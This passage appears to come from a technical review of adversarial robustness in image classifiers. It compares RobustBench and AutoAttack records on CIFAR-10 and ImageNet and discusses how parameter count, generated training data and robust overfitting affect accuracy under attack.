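RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed it in July 2026 and found that its newest entry dated from 2024. The top networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use the *MeanSparse* method (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training by blocking small variations of each feature around its mean. Networks outside that list include a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) and a much larger one for ImageNet from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li et al., 2024). The table adds the CIFAR-10 record from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024). The $\ell_\infty$ radius is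 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Result | Network | Parameters | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 94 layers, width 16 | Over 316 million | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu, Song and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | About 300 million | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Amini and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 94 layers, width 16 | Over 316 million | 75.3% |
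| ImageNet | Amini and colleagues | Swin-L | About 200 million | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | Wang, Li and colleagues | ViT-g | About 1 billion | 71.0% |

The two wide ResNets have the same architecture, so width can't explain the 1.6-point difference between them. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, about 6 points below the best network trained without attacks.

Perfect accuracy may be impossible on this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming these three people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable or created a convincing picture of something else. Excluding those images raises the network's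 accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Their extrapolated curves also level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Their best network used somewhat more than $10^{21}$, so the forecast extends far beyond the data. The human study is also small. Still, the invalid images are a problem for the definition of robust loss, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label.

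### Parameters or data?

To separate the two, Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from generative models, with almost every image used only once. They fitted the robust test loss (TRADES loss, which mixes clean and attacked performance) with

$$\frac{A}{P^a}+\frac{B}{n^b}+E,$$

where $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term and adding images shrinks only the second, so either one alone soon stops helping. For a fixed amount of computation and high-quality images, the best $P$ and $n$ grow at nearly the same rate, with fitted exponents of 0.48 and 0.52.

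This formula depends only on the total number of parameters, although some of their networks differ just in width and others in depth as well.

They tested this recommendation at the computing budget of the previous record. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the earlier network with 267 million. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $P$ times the number of images processed, so the smaller network could process about 3.4 times as many images. The earlier network was too large for its budget, but this doesn't mean that its parameters were harmful in themselves, since the best network was larger again when more computation was available.

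Wu, Song and colleagues varied size and training length separately. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs. Switching to ViT-L/2, which has over three times the parameters, added 0.9 points, and training the smaller network three times as long added 1.2. Using the larger network and training it five times as long added 3.7. That is more than the two separate gains combined, but the larger network had also trained for longer than the smaller one had, so the figures don't establish that size and training time reinforce each other. ViT-L is also deeper than ViT-B, not only wider.

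The ImageNet record is harder to interpret. Wang, Li and colleagues used about five times the parameters and a thousand times the data of earlier work. They also changed the training schedule, starting with single-step attacks on small images and finishing with three-step attacks at full resolution. We can't tell how much each change contributed to their 11.4-point margin over the previous best. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that even minor changes to the architecture and training scheme significantly affect robustness, so comparing models from different families is a poor way to measure the effect of size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares many existing vision models and finds that size helps more than data, but it tests black-box attacks instead of the norm-bounded gradient attacks considered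 here.

### What generated images do to the gap

Wu, Song and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on data. They kept the network and the number of epochs fixed and changed only the share of generated images in the training set. ViT-B/2's accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 56.9% with only CIFAR-10's own images to 73.8% with 90% generated images. Some of the 17-point difference is probably due to robust overfitting, since they tested the final checkpoint without early stopping.

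Robust overfitting seems largely to disappear with generated data. Rice and colleagues found that longer training on the original images made robust test error worse. With generated data, tripling the training time of ViT-B/2 improved it. This is expected if each image appears only once or twice. Before its first use, a generated image is as new to the network as a test image from the same generator, so training error and test error on generated images can hardly differ. The remaining error comes from an imperfect fit and from differences between generated and real images. In the scaling law, poorer images therefore raise $E$, the error that no amount of data removes.

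The gap on the real training images could still be large. Bartoldson and colleagues mixed in one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Over 500 million training samples, each real image appears about 1,250 times and each generated image about 1.5 times on average. A network could memorise the real images completely with little effect on the average training error. Whether adding generated data "closes the gap" therefore depends on which training images one counts, a choice that does not affect robust test error.

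The generator that Wu, Song and colleagues used was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Those images therefore contained enough information to train a much more robust classifier than direct adversarial training had produced. The experiments of Schmidt and colleagues had not ruled out this possibility.

The best results have come from raising $P$ while using generated data to lower $P/n$, so they are weak evidence about the regime that the interpolation theorems describe. If trained on CIFAR-10 alone, even the smallest network of Bartoldson and colleagues would have 120 parameters per training image. Their record network has only slightly more than one parameter per distinct generated image, and the ImageNet network of Wang, Li and colleagues has slightly less than one.
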